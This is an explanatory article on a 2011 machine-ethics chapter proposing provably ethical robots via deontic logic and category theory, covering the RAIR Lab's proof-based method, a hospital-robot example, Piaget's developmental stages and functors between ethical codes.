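# "Piagetian Roboethics via Category Theory": a 2011 proposal for provably ethical robots

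## Proving that a robot acts ethically: the work before the chapter, 2005–2008

*Piagetian Roboethics via Category Theory* (2011) is chapter 20 of *Machine Ethics*, a Cambridge University Press collection that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson edited. Selmer Bringsjord, of the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab in Troy, New York, wrote it with Joshua Taylor, Bram van Heuveln, Konstantine Arkoudas, Micah Clark and Ralph Wojtowicz. They propose to engineer ethically correct robots by enabling them to reason about systems of logic as well as inside them, an idea they take from the psychologist Jean Piaget and put into the terms of category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them. (The RAIR Lab's *Publication List* omits Clark and counts the two editors as authors; the book's table of contents, which the bookseller Fishpond reproduces, has the six names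 given here.)

The chapter builds on a method that Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Paul Bello presented in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, at a machine ethics symposium held by the American association for AI research in autumn 2005 (AAAI, 2005). Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) gave a more general account in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. They asked how people could know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield would keep to the ethical code they had chosen for it. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in 2000 that AI would inevitably produce robots that were both powerful and immoral. Bringsjord and colleagues answered that engineers can prevent this by letting a robot perform only actions it can prove permissible.

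### Logic, proof and obligation

A logical system is a formal language together with rules that fix which statements follow from which. A proof in such a system is a chain of statements, each of which is either an assumption or the result of applying a rule to earlier statements. Take two statements, p ("the robot withholds the drug") and q ("the patient is in pain"), and write → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not". A short proof runs as follows:

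1. Assume p → q: if the robot withholds the drug, the patient is in pain.
2. Assume ¬q: the patient is not in pain.
3. Suppose, to see where it leads, p: the robot withheld the drug.
4. From lines 1 and 3, q follows: the patient is in pain.
5. Line 4 contradicts line 2, so the supposition in line 3 is false: ¬p.
6. Hence (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p), with no assumptions left over.

The Logic Theorist, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, proved this theorem in 1956. A machine can carry out the six lines because nothing in them depends on what p and q mean. For the same reason, the proof gives no evidence that line 1 is true of any actual patient.

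A theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs in a logical system, or checks them. It is usually paired with a model finder, which looks for a situation in which all the assumptions hold but the conclusion fails. If it finds one, no proof exists. Many provers use resolution, which produces proofs that few people can read. Bringsjord and colleagues preferred natural deduction, the style of the example above, because they wanted human overseers to be able to follow the robot's reasoning and intervene in it.

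Deontic logic adds operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. The standard version has one basic operator, Ought(P), for "it ought to be the case that P", and defines P as permissible exactly when ¬P is not obligatory. By one of its axioms, if it ought to be that P implies Q, and P ought to be the case, then Q ought to be the case. By another, if P ought to be the case, then it is not true that ¬P ought to be the case.

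Standard deontic logic does not represent agents. "The patient ought to receive the drug" does not specify who should give it, and a robot must be able to determine whether the duty is its own. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a multi-agent deontic logic by the philosopher John Horty. In 2004, Yuko Murakami had supplied axioms for this logic and proved that a program can always determine whether a formula is a theorem. The logic has two operators that standard deontic logic lacks. Ought[R](P) means that robot R ought to see to it that P, and Does[R](P) means that R does see to it.

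### From an ethical code to a working robot

The method starts with human overseers choosing an ethical code, a set of rules of conduct. Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference about which code they choose. Overseers could mix theories, with a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a stricter, duty-based rule for mercy killing. For a hospital, the code would have to classify particular medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.

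Logicians then translate the code into formulas of a deontic logic and add two more sets of formulas. One states general truths, for instance that if one moment is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third. The other describes the place where the robot works, including its floor plan. The robot uses all three sets as premises in its reasoning.

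Next, programmers encode that logic's proof rules in a reasoning system. Arkoudas and Bringsjord used Athena, which Arkoudas had developed. Athena lets users write proofs, have them checked by machine, and call on automatic provers and model finders. The robot then needs a proof that each meaningful action is at least permissible before taking it. To prevent the robot from meeting this condition by doing nothing, a second condition requires it to perform every relevant action that the code makes obligatory, except where obligations tie or conflict.

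Sometimes the machine will reach no verdict, and the robot must then suspend its behaviour while human overseers use the reasoning system to investigate. In the lecture slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) argued for keeping people involved because machines are "such dim reasoners".

Bringsjord and colleagues distinguish two grounds for trusting software, testing and proof. A tester infers from successful trials that the software will continue to behave well, but it could still fail on the next case. With a proof that the software behaves as intended, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. They say they see no other approach that would work, without claiming that none could, though Bringsjord's slides call logic "our only hope". By 2008, Bringsjord was arguing in *The Logicist Manifesto* that logic-based AI should become a field of its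 own.

### Two robots in an intensive care unit

The worked example is set in a hospital in 2020. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but likely to recover. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very costly drug controls. Each robot can take one bad action. R1 can end H1's life support without human authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise soon die (the action *term*). R2 can delay H2's medication to save the hospital money (*delay*).

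Four codes are candidates for governing the two robots. J is a harsh utilitarian code, and J⋆ extends it to the second robot. O is closer to common sense, and O⋆ extends it to the first robot.

| Code | What it requires | Can one prove that the best outcome follows? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends H1's life support | No |
| J⋆ | Everything in J; R2 delays H2's medication | No |
| O | R2 does not delay H2's medication | No |
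| O⋆ | Everything in O; R1 does not end H1's life support | Yes |

A separate set of formulas ranks the four possible outcomes. The best (+!!) is that H1 stays on life support and H2 gets the drug. It is bad (−) if H1 stays on life support but H2 goes without the drug, worse (−!) if R1 ends H1's life support while H2 gets the drug, and worst (−!!) if both patients are harmed. Bringsjord and colleagues used signs instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that someone must be adding up utilities.

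The overseers assume each code in turn and check whether (+!!) follows. It does under O⋆, which includes O's rule that R2 ought not to delay the medication and adds that R1 ought not to end life support. If both robots comply, H1 stays on life support and H2 gets the drug, which is the combination labeled (+!!) in the ranking. O alone is not enough to prove (+!!), because it contains no rule for R1, which might or might not end life support. J requires the killing, and the same kind of argument shows that J⋆ leads to the worst outcome.

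The argument relies heavily on the step from what a robot ought to do to what it does. To make this step, Bringsjord and colleagues assume that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to P, then it does see to P. They call such obligations stringent. The codes contain only single obligations, and the paper leaves the question of whether these are stringent to human oversight and the interactive system.

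The ranking of outcomes matters just as much. R1's motive is to help the five people waiting for organs, but no formula in the ranking mentions them. An overseer who counted their deaths would rank the outcomes differently, and the same method might then lead them to choose J. The example shows how to find the code that secures a chosen result, but someone must first decide which result is best. It also compares rules within one logic, whereas the 2011 chapter calls for robots that reason about logical systems themselves.

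Other researchers have since reproduced the result with different tools. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, rewrote the example in standard deontic logic because they considered Horty's logic essentially the same. They translated the formulas into a description logic (a language for defining concepts and the relations between them). They then used Hyper, a theorem prover built at Koblenz, to show that no situation exists in which all the formulas hold, O⋆ is in force, and it is still permissible for the best outcome not to occur. Further runs confirmed that J, J⋆ and O do not secure the best outcome. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, reported running times of 2.596 seconds for Hyper and 2.548 seconds for Pellet, a second reasoner used for comparison.

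The re-proof establishes slightly less than the original. It shows that the best outcome cannot permissibly fail, and therefore *ought* to come about, but not that the robots will do what they ought. Bringsjord and colleagues relied on their assumption about stringent obligations for that further step, and the later version has no equivalent assumption.

### What "guaranteed" means

The 2011 chapter's subtitle refers to robots whose decisions are "guaranteed to be ethically correct". In the 2006 method, the guarantee is a proof that a given ethical code permits an action, under stated assumptions about the situation. The guarantee holds if those assumptions are true and the prover is sound, meaning it never accepts a conclusion that does not follow. The re-proof in Hyper and Pellet is some evidence of soundness, at least for the hospital example, because an error specific to Athena would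 be unlikely to recur in those systems.

Proving that an action is permissible under a code does not show whether the code is good. Under code J, R1 ought to end H1's life support, and in deontic logic whatever is obligatory is also permissible, so R1 could produce a valid proof that killing its patient is permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of code to human overseers, and they advise against deploying robots in life-or-death situations where ethicists and computer scientists cannot state the governing principles in clear English.

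In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) doubt that the method is as neutral between ethical theories as it is meant to be. They write that deontic logics suit systems of law-like permissions and prohibitions, but not theories that judge an act by its consequences. Horty's logic partly addresses this objection, since it is a utilitarian formulation of what agents ought to do. But the hospital example makes little use of this, and even its "utilitarian" code J is written as a flat command, with no weighing of lives.

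Human wrongdoing causes a more technical difficulty, which Bringsjord and colleagues themselves raise with a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones, a surgeon, ought to perform a lifesaving operation. It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient he will. If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will, and Jones does not operate. All four statements could be true in a real hospital. But by the first axiom given above, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, while the last two imply that he ought not to, and the second axiom rules out having both obligations. Furbach and colleagues gave the prover Hyper a case of the same form, about a thief and a punishment, and it found the contradiction.

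A contradiction is serious for a robot that acts on proofs, because in classical logic every statement follows from one. If a surgeon's lapse were entered as a premise, the robot could prove that every action is permissible. Some logics can handle duties that arise when other duties are broken, but in 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues were still working to mechanise them.

Speed is another problem, because richer logics generally make proofs slower and useful ethical codes may need rich logics. The hospital example avoids general statements about all robots and all humans, but even the first clause of Isaac Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not harm a human being, needs them. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that the code, general truths and local facts would total no more than about four million formulas, which they thought provers could already handle fast enough. That estimate is for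 typical cases, so a proof might still not finish before a patient's condition changes. Suspending the robot until it receives instructions is not a safe default in an intensive care unit either, because a patient can die during the wait.

### When the inputs are wrong

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Briggs argued that even if the logicists had a perfect ethical reasoner, a robot using it could still behave unethically. A robot has to turn raw perception into statements such as "that soldier is surrendering", and the reasoner works from those statements whether or not they are true. To isolate the problem, Briggs imagined a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down soda-can towers belonging to anyone except its operator. In the example, the red tower in the room belongs to someone else.

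The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower. But when the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it drives through the cans, because it has not been programmed to infer what driving forward will do. Programmers can add that inference, but a falling tower can also knock over others, and a robot that checked every possible consequence of every movement would never move. This is a version of the frame problem, the old difficulty of getting a machine to consider the relevant effects of an action and ignore the rest.

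The operator can also succeed by lying, for example by telling the robot that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower is really green. An improved robot relies on its own sensors, so the operator says that the owner has given the tower away. A third design disregards what people say once they have given a forbidden order, but this makes it useless to honest people who forgot which tower was whose.

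The 2006 safeguard suspends the robot when there is no verdict. It does not catch these cases, because the deceived robot has a verdict, validly proved from a false premise.

Logicists can best reply by conceding that the guarantee was always conditional on its premises, and pointing out that any other kind of controller, including one trained on examples, also depends on how it interprets the scene. The premises of a proof are at least explicit, so an investigator can find "the tower is green" and trace who supplied it. Logicists can also extend the reasoning to the premises themselves. Briggs suggests that the robot find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the order will do, and wants it done anyway. These questions concern knowledge and intention, and Arkoudas and Bringsjord had already implemented a logic of knowledge by 2005. *Automated argument adjudication to solve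 ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) later addressed the case of an artificial agent that must judge what other agents have told it before it can solve an ethical problem.

Briggs sees nothing that rules out a solution in principle, though it may be a long way off. A robot that weighs testimony is harder to deceive, but it still depends on its inputs, because it needs premises about whom to trust and a capable liar will try to manipulate those.

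## Piaget on thinking beyond formal logic, and Bringsjord's use of it

A robot using the 2006 method derives conclusions within one logic. In *Piagetian Roboethics via Category Theory*, Bringsjord and colleagues want a robot to go further, because they accept Piaget's view that sophisticated human thinking goes beyond abstract reasoning within a logical system. Piaget held that people normally grow up to reason formally, and that some go on to reason about formal systems. Psychologists have attacked the first claim since the 1960s, and Bringsjord has defended it since the 1990s.

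### From rattles to hypotheses

Piaget (1896–1980) studied how children come to know things. He divided their development into four stages, although Campbell (2006), in *Jean Piaget's Genetic Epistemology*, argues that the stages mattered less to Piaget than the mental structures behind them.

In the sensorimotor stage, infants know things by acting on them. Piaget ran a string from some rattles to the right wrist of his son Laurent, who was not yet three months old, and Laurent found that shaking his arm made the rattles move. In the preoperational stage, children use words and pictures to stand for things but make errors of logic. When an experimenter shows children under six ten toy dogs and five toy cats and asks whether there are more dogs or more animals, most answer "dogs". In the concrete operational stage, children answer correctly and can usually explain why. Piaget credited them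 with a "grouping", a mental structure for combining the classes of dogs and cats into the class of animals and separating them again.

Formal operations, the fourth stage, begin at about twelve. A person at this stage can reason from a hypothesis without believing it and without the objects at hand. In *The Growth of Logical Thinking from Childhood to Adolescence* (1958), Bärbel Inhelder and Piaget tested this with a pendulum. Participants could change the length of the string, the weight on it, the height of release and the force of the push, and had to find out which of these determines how fast the pendulum swings. Younger children tended to change several things at once, such as length and weight, and then concluded that both mattered. Adolescents changed one factor while keeping the others constant, and concluded that only length matters.

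Inhelder and Piaget inferred that adolescents start from everything that could happen and treat what actually happens as one of those possibilities. If p is "the string is short" and q is "the swing is fast", there are four possible combinations: both, p alone, q alone, or neither. An experimenter might observe any selection of these four, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. "If p then q", for example, is the pattern in which p alone never occurs.

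Inhelder and Piaget credited adolescents with all sixteen patterns and with ways of moving between them. For example, "p or q" can be changed to its negation ("neither p nor q"), its reciprocal ("not p or not q") or its correlative ("p and q"). Making two different moves in succession has the same effect as making the third, and repeating a move undoes it. Together with the move that changes nothing, these three therefore form what mathematicians call a group. Crediting adolescents with this structure is more an interpretation of the experiment than a finding, since someone could learn to vary one thing at a time without mastering all sixteen patterns.

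### Wason's four cards

In 1966 the British psychologist Peter Wason published a problem that most educated adults get wrong. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, T, 4 and 7. Suppose someone claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to decide whether the claim is true?

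The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would refute the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. Bringsjord, Noel and Bringsjord (1998), in *In Defense of Logical Minds*, estimated that about 5% of educated people get this right. Most people see that they should turn over the E but miss the 7. Choosing the 7 requires inferring "if not q then not p" from "if p then q", the theorem that the Logic Theorist proved in 1956.

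Wason remembered that the early experiments met "grave looks from dedicated Piagetians", because adults should not fail so simple a test if formal operations arrive at twelve. Performance also depends on the content of the rule, which it should not if people have a general-purpose logic. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox used the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and many more people chose correctly. Some psychologists concluded that people have separate schemas for permissions and obligations rather than a single logic for every subject.

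Bringsjord and colleagues defend the thesis, which they attribute to Piaget, that humans naturally develop the ability to deduce conclusions on any subject at the level of elementary first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", with "all" and "some" added). Many educated adults fail at this kind of deduction, which they blame on schooling. They point out that many educated adults also cannot divide fractions, yet nobody concludes that humans are incapable of arithmetic. If a critic insists that "naturally" means "without special teaching", they settle for the weaker thesis that people would reach this level if schools taught logic as they teach arithmetic.

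Earlier researchers had found that training people in logic did not improve their performance on such problems. Bringsjord and colleagues respond that ordinary training quickly covers rules for manipulating symbols but omits how to prove that a conclusion does *not* follow, how to reason with diagrams, and how to translate a problem from English into first-order logic. Their students learned all three using Hyperproof, a teaching program that combines formulas with pictures, and, to some degree, the theorem prover OTTER. For Wason's problem, students typed in the rule, the visible faces of the cards, the fact that no number is both even and odd, and the supposition that the 7 has a vowel behind it. OTTER then derived a contradiction.

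At the start of the first course, 20% of students solved the card problem, and at the end over 80% solved what the paper calls "a formal analogue" of it. Bringsjord and colleagues report similar gains on three other puzzles and in two further experiments. The 2011 chapter cites a follow-up by Rinella, Bringsjord and Yang (2001) whose title states the thesis: *Efficacious logic instruction: People are not irremediably poor deductive reasoners*.

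These results are weaker than they look. The 1998 paper gives no sample sizes or comparison group, and the students took different tests at the start and end. A comparison group matters because classes differ widely. By Bringsjord's count, 10% of students beginning a general psychology course solved the card problem, against 60% in a logic programming course. Students who have spent a term putting puzzles into formulas should also do well on a formal puzzle, but this does not show that they reason the same way about everything else.

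The evidence on that point is mixed. Nisbett, in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, reports that a course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' ability to solve everyday "if … then" problems. Two years of graduate study in philosophy did not help with these either, though it improved some syllogistic reasoning and the ability to find counterarguments. By contrast, Stenning (1995), in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, compared a Hyperproof course with a traditional one and found significant transfer from logic courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems. Stenning's result supports Bringsjord's view that logic can be taught, but gives less support to his diagnosis that traditional teaching is to blame.

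*Teaching Logic* (1998), a conference paper from the same year as Bringsjord's, attributes some of the errors partly to the wording of Wason's rule, so they may not be errors of logic. It points out that "a vowel is not paired with an odd number" is equivalent to the rule and easier to understand. The "if" in Wason's version suggests some underlying connection between the letters and the numbers, which may send people looking for the wrong thing.

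The weaker thesis also departs from Piaget, because it describes what people can learn to do, whereas he was describing how they develop. As Nisbett notes, Piaget insisted that nobody can teach such rules and that people acquire them only by living in the world. *In Defense of the Neo-Piagetian Approach* (Licato and Bringsjord, 2011) limits the thesis itself to people who are neurobiologically normal, nurtured and "sufficiently educated". This version is plausible, and Wason's results no longer contradict it, because his subjects may not have had enough of the right education.

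Work on robots can proceed without settling this dispute, because OTTER solves the card problem whether or not people can. What lies beyond formal operations matters more to the 2011 proposal.

### Reasoning about systems of axioms

For Piaget himself, thinking beyond formal logic meant building axiom systems. According to *Self-Evolvability for Cognitive Systems*, a book chapter on machines that modify their own structure, Piaget wrote that axiomatic schemas are to formal schemas what formal schemas are to concrete operations. At the concrete stage, a child groups and orders objects. A formal reasoner works on statements about objects, and a post-formal reasoner works on systems of statements and their rules of proof.

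In geometry, for example, a pupil who proves from Euclid's axioms that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is reasoning inside a system. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians replaced Euclid's axiom about parallel lines with a contrary one and asked whether the result was consistent. Eugenio Beltrami answered in 1868 by translating the new geometry into the old, reading "line" as a certain kind of curve on a surface. His translation showed that any contradiction in the new geometry would also appear in Euclid's, which no proof inside either geometry could have shown.

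Such work may not need a new kind of thinking. Beltrami's argument is a deduction about geometries instead of triangles, and logicians likewise prove theorems about logics by ordinary mathematical reasoning. Piaget's proportion may therefore describe a change in what people reason about rather than a further stage of mental development.

### The argument from a fixed code

*Self-Evolvability for Cognitive Systems* credits Yang and Bringsjord (2005) with the step from psychology to machines. They warned that an automaton confined to formal operations may stagnate and inevitably fail, because its code will recommend actions in situations that require a completely different code. Set out in full, the argument runs:

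1. A robot that reasons only inside a logical system acts on the code its designers put there.
2. Robots will meet situations that call for a different code.
3. Reasoning inside a code does not reveal that the code is the wrong one.
4. A robot that can compare and exchange codes can find this out and change its behaviour.
5. So an ethically correct robot must be able to reason over logical systems.

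A ward robot's code might require it to give every patient the prescribed drug on schedule. Suppose an earthquake then fills the hospital, only one dose remains, and the doctors switch to triage, which reserves scarce drugs for the patients they are most likely to save. The robot would still give the dose to the next patient on the schedule, and it could prove that it ought to. The 2006 safeguard would not suspend the robot, because the robot would have reached a verdict.

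The example makes it plausible that a robot can face situations its ethical code does not fit, and that a valid proof will not reveal the mismatch. But it does not show that the robot itself must notice the mismatch, since the doctors noticed it and could load a triage code. Bringsjord and colleagues must also assume that people will sometimes be too slow or too far away to intervene, which is reasonable for a robot on a battlefield but less so for one in a staffed hospital.

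A designer could also avoid the problem by writing one larger code. Suppose each code Cᵢ, from C₁ to Cₙ, has a condition Kᵢ that describes the situations it suits. For every rule r in Cᵢ, the larger code contains the rule Kᵢ → r. In normal times the robot derives the duty to follow the schedule, and once the hospital declares a disaster it derives the duties of triage. The robot uses the same logical system throughout, and an ordinary theorem prover can derive all its duties.

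This objection succeeds where designers can list the situations in advance and write all the codes in one logic. The larger code is also easier to reconcile with the 2006 guarantee, since overseers can inspect everything the robot will ever act on. If a robot may exchange its code, proving that an action is permissible under the current code is not enough, because the robot must also have chosen the right code. But the larger code is harder to maintain. Two conditions may hold at once and produce contradictory duties, so designers must check the codes against each other, and ten codes make 45 pairs.

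Unforeseen situations are harder for both designs. A larger code has no condition for a disaster that nobody imagined. A robot that chooses among codes needs some standard for choosing, such as "prefer the code under which the fewest patients die". If its designers can state that standard, they can also put it in the larger code. Otherwise, it is unclear what the robot would reason with.

The objection is harder to sustain when the codes belong to different logics. Some logics, unlike the classical one, let a person have two incompatible duties without every action becoming permissible. Putting "if" in front of each rule cannot merge codes from different logics, because the same premises can have different consequences in each. A designer could still move to a stronger logic that treats formulas as objects and contains statements such as "r follows from code C₁ in logic L₁". This would be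 one large system again, but a robot using it would be reasoning about logical systems, which is what Bringsjord and colleagues propose. The case for their proposal is therefore much stronger when ethical codes need different logics than when they differ only in their rules.

### Category theory in developmental psychology

Bringsjord and colleagues chose category theory to describe mappings between logical systems. Piaget had turned to the same mathematics late in life, for a different purpose. Ireson-Paine (2013) gathered evidence of this in *Categories in developmental psychology!*, a post to a mailing list for category theorists. Piaget had described thinking mainly as transforming things, such as combining classes or undoing a combination. From the late 1960s he gave equal weight to comparing things, and used the category theorist's word "morphism" for a comparison that respects the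 structure of both things compared. He and his collaborators wrote about the subject in *Morphisms and Categories: Comparing and Transforming*.

Philip Davidson tested the idea in 1986 on 72 children aged five to seven, in a study whose abstract Ireson-Paine reproduces. Each child matched coloured tiles to the sections of a game board while preserving a relation or operation shown in a picture. The children's grasp of such mappings accompanied or preceded their operational reasoning. This makes it harder to link Piaget's categories directly to post-formal thought. If five-year-olds can make structure-preserving mappings, then such mappings are not what makes thinking post-formal, and comparing two logics is advanced because the logics themselves are advanced.

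Graeme Halford and William Wilson published *A Category Theory Approach to Cognitive Development* in 1980. They remarked that nobody in psychology except Piaget and his co-workers seemed to have used category theory. They treated understanding as a structure-preserving mapping between a problem and something the child can already represent. Halford later ranked these mappings by how many things a person must hold in mind at once. The first level matches single elements, the second matches relations between two elements, the third matches systems of three, and the fourth matches relations between whole operations. A child needs a system of three, for example, to work out that A is larger than C from the facts that A is larger than B and B is larger than C. *Self-Evolvability for Cognitive Systems* matches these four levels to Piaget's four stages, but lists no Halford level for post-formal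 thinking.

The same chapter describes later work by Phillips and colleagues (2009) that connects this inference about size with the question about dogs and animals. They model the size inference with a product, which combines two objects so that each can be recovered, as an ordered pair yields its first and second members. They model the question about dogs and animals with a coproduct, into which two objects both map, as dogs and cats both map into animals. Reversing all the arrows turns one construction into the other, which would explain why the two abilities develop along similar lines.

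A recent preprint, *A structural approach in cognitive developmental research with category theory*, tries to repair the mathematics of Piaget's groupings. In a grouping, adding a class to itself and then subtracting it gives an answer that depends on where the brackets go. Dogs together with dogs are just dogs, so A + A = A. Then (A + A) − A = A − A = 0, but A + (A − A) = A + 0 = A. The preprint recasts a grouping as a groupoid, a category in which every arrow has an inverse, and arranges its objects so that some pairs have a "join", the smallest class containing both. Combining classes now means joining objects, so a class combined with itself is still the same class, and undoing means reversing arrows.

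## The proposal: robots that reason about logical systems

In *Piagetian Roboethics via Category Theory*, Bringsjord and colleagues want robots to reason "over, rather than merely in," logical systems that formalise, for example, codes of conduct for combat robots. Bringsjord thinks people who make ethical decisions rationally depend on mappings that preserve one system's structure in another. The paper uses category theory to state these mappings precisely enough for a machine to work with them.

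Co-author Joshua Taylor's website lists an earlier version, from 2009, as a paper for a roboethics workshop at ICRA, a large robotics conference, with T. Housten as a seventh author. *Roboethics Workshop at IEEE Conference in Japan* (2008), a Moral Machines blog post, announced the workshop for 19 May in Kobe. The 2009 abstract called the paper an extended abstract that offered an approach "rather than the results of" research. By 2011 this had become "rather than the final results of".

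Neither summary mentions a robot carrying out a task. The chapter cites two papers by David Touretzky and colleagues on Tekkotsu, a software framework for programming robots such as Sony's AIBO dog. But the citations do not show that anyone ran the proposal on a robot, so the case for it rests on what the mathematics can do.

### Categories and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows. Each arrow f runs from one object, its domain (dom f), to an object that may be the same or different, its codomain (cod f). Arrows must obey these rules:

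- If f runs from A to B and g runs from B to C, there is an arrow g ∘ f ("f, then g") from A to C.
- Grouping makes no difference to a chain: h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f.
- Every object A has an identity arrow id_A from A to itself, which changes nothing when chained with another arrow. If f runs from A to B, then f ∘ id_A = f and id_B ∘ f = f.

Railway stations and the journeys between them form a category. A journey from Troy to Albany followed by one from Albany to New York is a journey from Troy to New York, and staying at a station is that station's identity.

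A functor F maps one category to another. It assigns an object F(A) to every object A, and to every arrow f from A to B an arrow F(f) from F(A) to F(B). It must satisfy two laws:

- F(id_A) = id_F(A)
- F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f)

By the second law, chaining two arrows and then translating the result gives the same arrow as translating each and then chaining.

### Proofs as arrows

The chapter reviews how to treat a deductive system as a category, citing a 1968 paper on the subject by the mathematician Joachim Lambek. The objects are formulas, and an arrow from A to B is a proof of B from the assumption A. Joining a proof of B from A to a proof of C from B gives a proof of C from A. The identity arrow on A is the trivial proof of A from A.

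The laws hold only if some proofs that look different count as the same. For example, restating the assumption at the start of a proof adds a line, but the identity law makes the longer proof equal to the original. The simplest convention puts one arrow from A to B if B is provable from A, and none otherwise. This is enough to show whether a robot can prove that an action is permissible, but it discards the text of the proof, which Bringsjord and colleagues had wanted human overseers to be able to read. A finer convention allows several arrows from A to B and equates only proofs that differ in trivial ways.

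Arrows can also describe the logical connectives. The formula "A and B" is a product, with one arrow to A and another to B. A proof from several premises is therefore a single arrow from the premises joined by "and" to the conclusion. Proofs of C from "A and B" correspond to proofs of "if B then C" from A alone. A theorem, which needs no assumptions, is an arrow from a formula that is always true.

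If each ethical code is a category of this kind, a functor from one code to another maps formulas to formulas and proofs to proofs.

### A ward code and a triage code

The hospital robot from the earthquake example can illustrate this (the example is not from the chapter). Suppose it has one code for normal days on the ward and another for triage, with these formulas:

| Ward code | Triage code |
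|---|---|
| D: a dose is due for this patient | H: this patient has the highest priority |
| O: the robot ought to give the dose | O′: the robot ought to give the dose |
| P: the robot may give the dose | P′: the robot may give the dose |
| (no counterpart) | K: the robot may keep the dose for someone else |

The ward code has a proof r₁ from D to O, because it requires the robot to give every dose on schedule. It also has a proof r₂ from O to P, because whatever is obligatory is permissible. Chaining them gives r₂ ∘ r₁, a proof from D to P. These three proofs and the three identities make six arrows.

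The triage code has a proof s₁ from H to O′ and a proof s₂ from O′ to P′. The drug is scarce, so if the robot may give this patient a dose, it must not leave the dose unused. This gives a third proof, s₃, from P′ back to O′. No proof connects K with the other formulas. By convention, both categories have at most one arrow from any formula to another.

The functor F sends each ward formula to the triage formula in the same row of the table. It sends r₁ to s₁, r₂ to s₂, r₂ ∘ r₁ to the triage proof from H to P′, and each identity to the identity on the translated formula.

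The identity law holds because F(id_D) = id_H, F(id_O) = id_O′ and F(id_P) = id_P′. The composition law also holds. The only chain in the ward code without an identity is r₁ followed by r₂, and F(r₂ ∘ r₁) is the proof from H to P′, which is s₂ ∘ s₁, or F(r₂) ∘ F(r₁). Chains with an identity also satisfy the law; for example, F(r₁ ∘ id_D) = F(r₁) = s₁ = s₁ ∘ id_H.

The functor F turns the ward proof that the robot may give a dose that is due into a triage proof that it may give a dose to a patient with the highest priority. The same holds for any proof in any code, however long. The functor translates each step, and the translated steps form a proof of the translated conclusion. A robot with such a functor does not have to search for the proof again.

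### What the functor laws do not require

F translates proofs, but the translation of a true statement can be false. For example, a dose may be due for a patient who does not have the highest priority. Then D is true and its translation H is false. The robot would still have a valid triage proof from H to P′, but it could not use that proof for this patient.

A functor can also lead to a code with more proofs than the original. In the ward code, nobody can prove O from P, because the robot may do things it has no duty to do. In the triage code, s₃ is a proof of O′ from P′. The 2006 method relies on missing proofs to restrain a robot, so if more actions are provably permissible or obligatory under the new code, the robot will do more. Designers who want to rule this out need a full functor, one in which every arrow from F(A) to F(B) is the translation of some arrow from A to B. F is not full,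 because no ward proof translates into s₃.

The laws do not require a translation to preserve the meaning of "permitted". Let G send D, O and P all to K, and every ward proof to id_K. Both laws hold, since id_K ∘ id_K = id_K, but G translates "the robot ought to give the dose" as "the robot may keep the dose for someone else".

Designers can exclude G by requiring the translation to preserve more structure. In standard deontic logic, if B is provable from A, then Ought(B) is provable from Ought(A). Under the simple convention, "ought" is therefore a functor from the category of all formulas in the logic to itself. Designers could require that translating Ought(A) gives the same result as translating A and then applying the new code's "ought". G fails this test because K is a permission. The test ensures that duties are translated as duties, but not that they are duties to do the same thing,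 so someone must still check that "give the dose" means the same thing after translation.

The existence of a functor also doesn't count in favour of the code it leads to. Suppose the new code uses classical logic and contains a contradiction, so that everything is provable in it. Under the simple convention, any mapping from ward formulas to its formulas is then a functor, because the required arrows always exist. An inconsistent code is therefore the easiest kind to translate into. This matters because of Chisholm's paradox about the surgeon.

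### Translation at the lab before the chapter

The RAIR Lab had worked on translation before applying it to ethics. In April 2005, a US intelligence research office began sponsoring IKRIS, an 18-month workshop to help analysts use different reasoning programs together. The programs included Slate, which the lab had built for constructing and checking arguments; KANI, from Stanford, IBM and Battelle; and Cycorp's Noöscape. Each had its own ontology, meaning its vocabulary and the assumptions that relate its terms.

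*Provability-Based Semantic Interoperability Between Knowledgebases and Databases via Translation Graphs*, a master's thesis by Taylor (2007) that Bringsjord supervised, describes how the teams connected the programs. They wrote two translators for each program, one into a shared "intertheory" and one back. Ten programs need 20 translators this way, whereas writing one for every ordered pair would take 90, or n(n − 1) for n programs. To send information from Slate to KANI, the teams chained the translator from Slate into the intertheory with the one from the intertheory into KANI. This is composition as in a category, with programs as objects and translators as arrows.

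The teams also tested round trips by translating a Slate knowledge base into Common Logic, a standard language for exchanging such information, and back. Slate still answered three test queries correctly. In another test, KANI used a translated Slate knowledge base to confirm a hypothesis. A perfect round trip would be an identity arrow, returning everything unchanged. Three correct answers are only weak evidence of that, but they are the kind of evidence an analyst needs.

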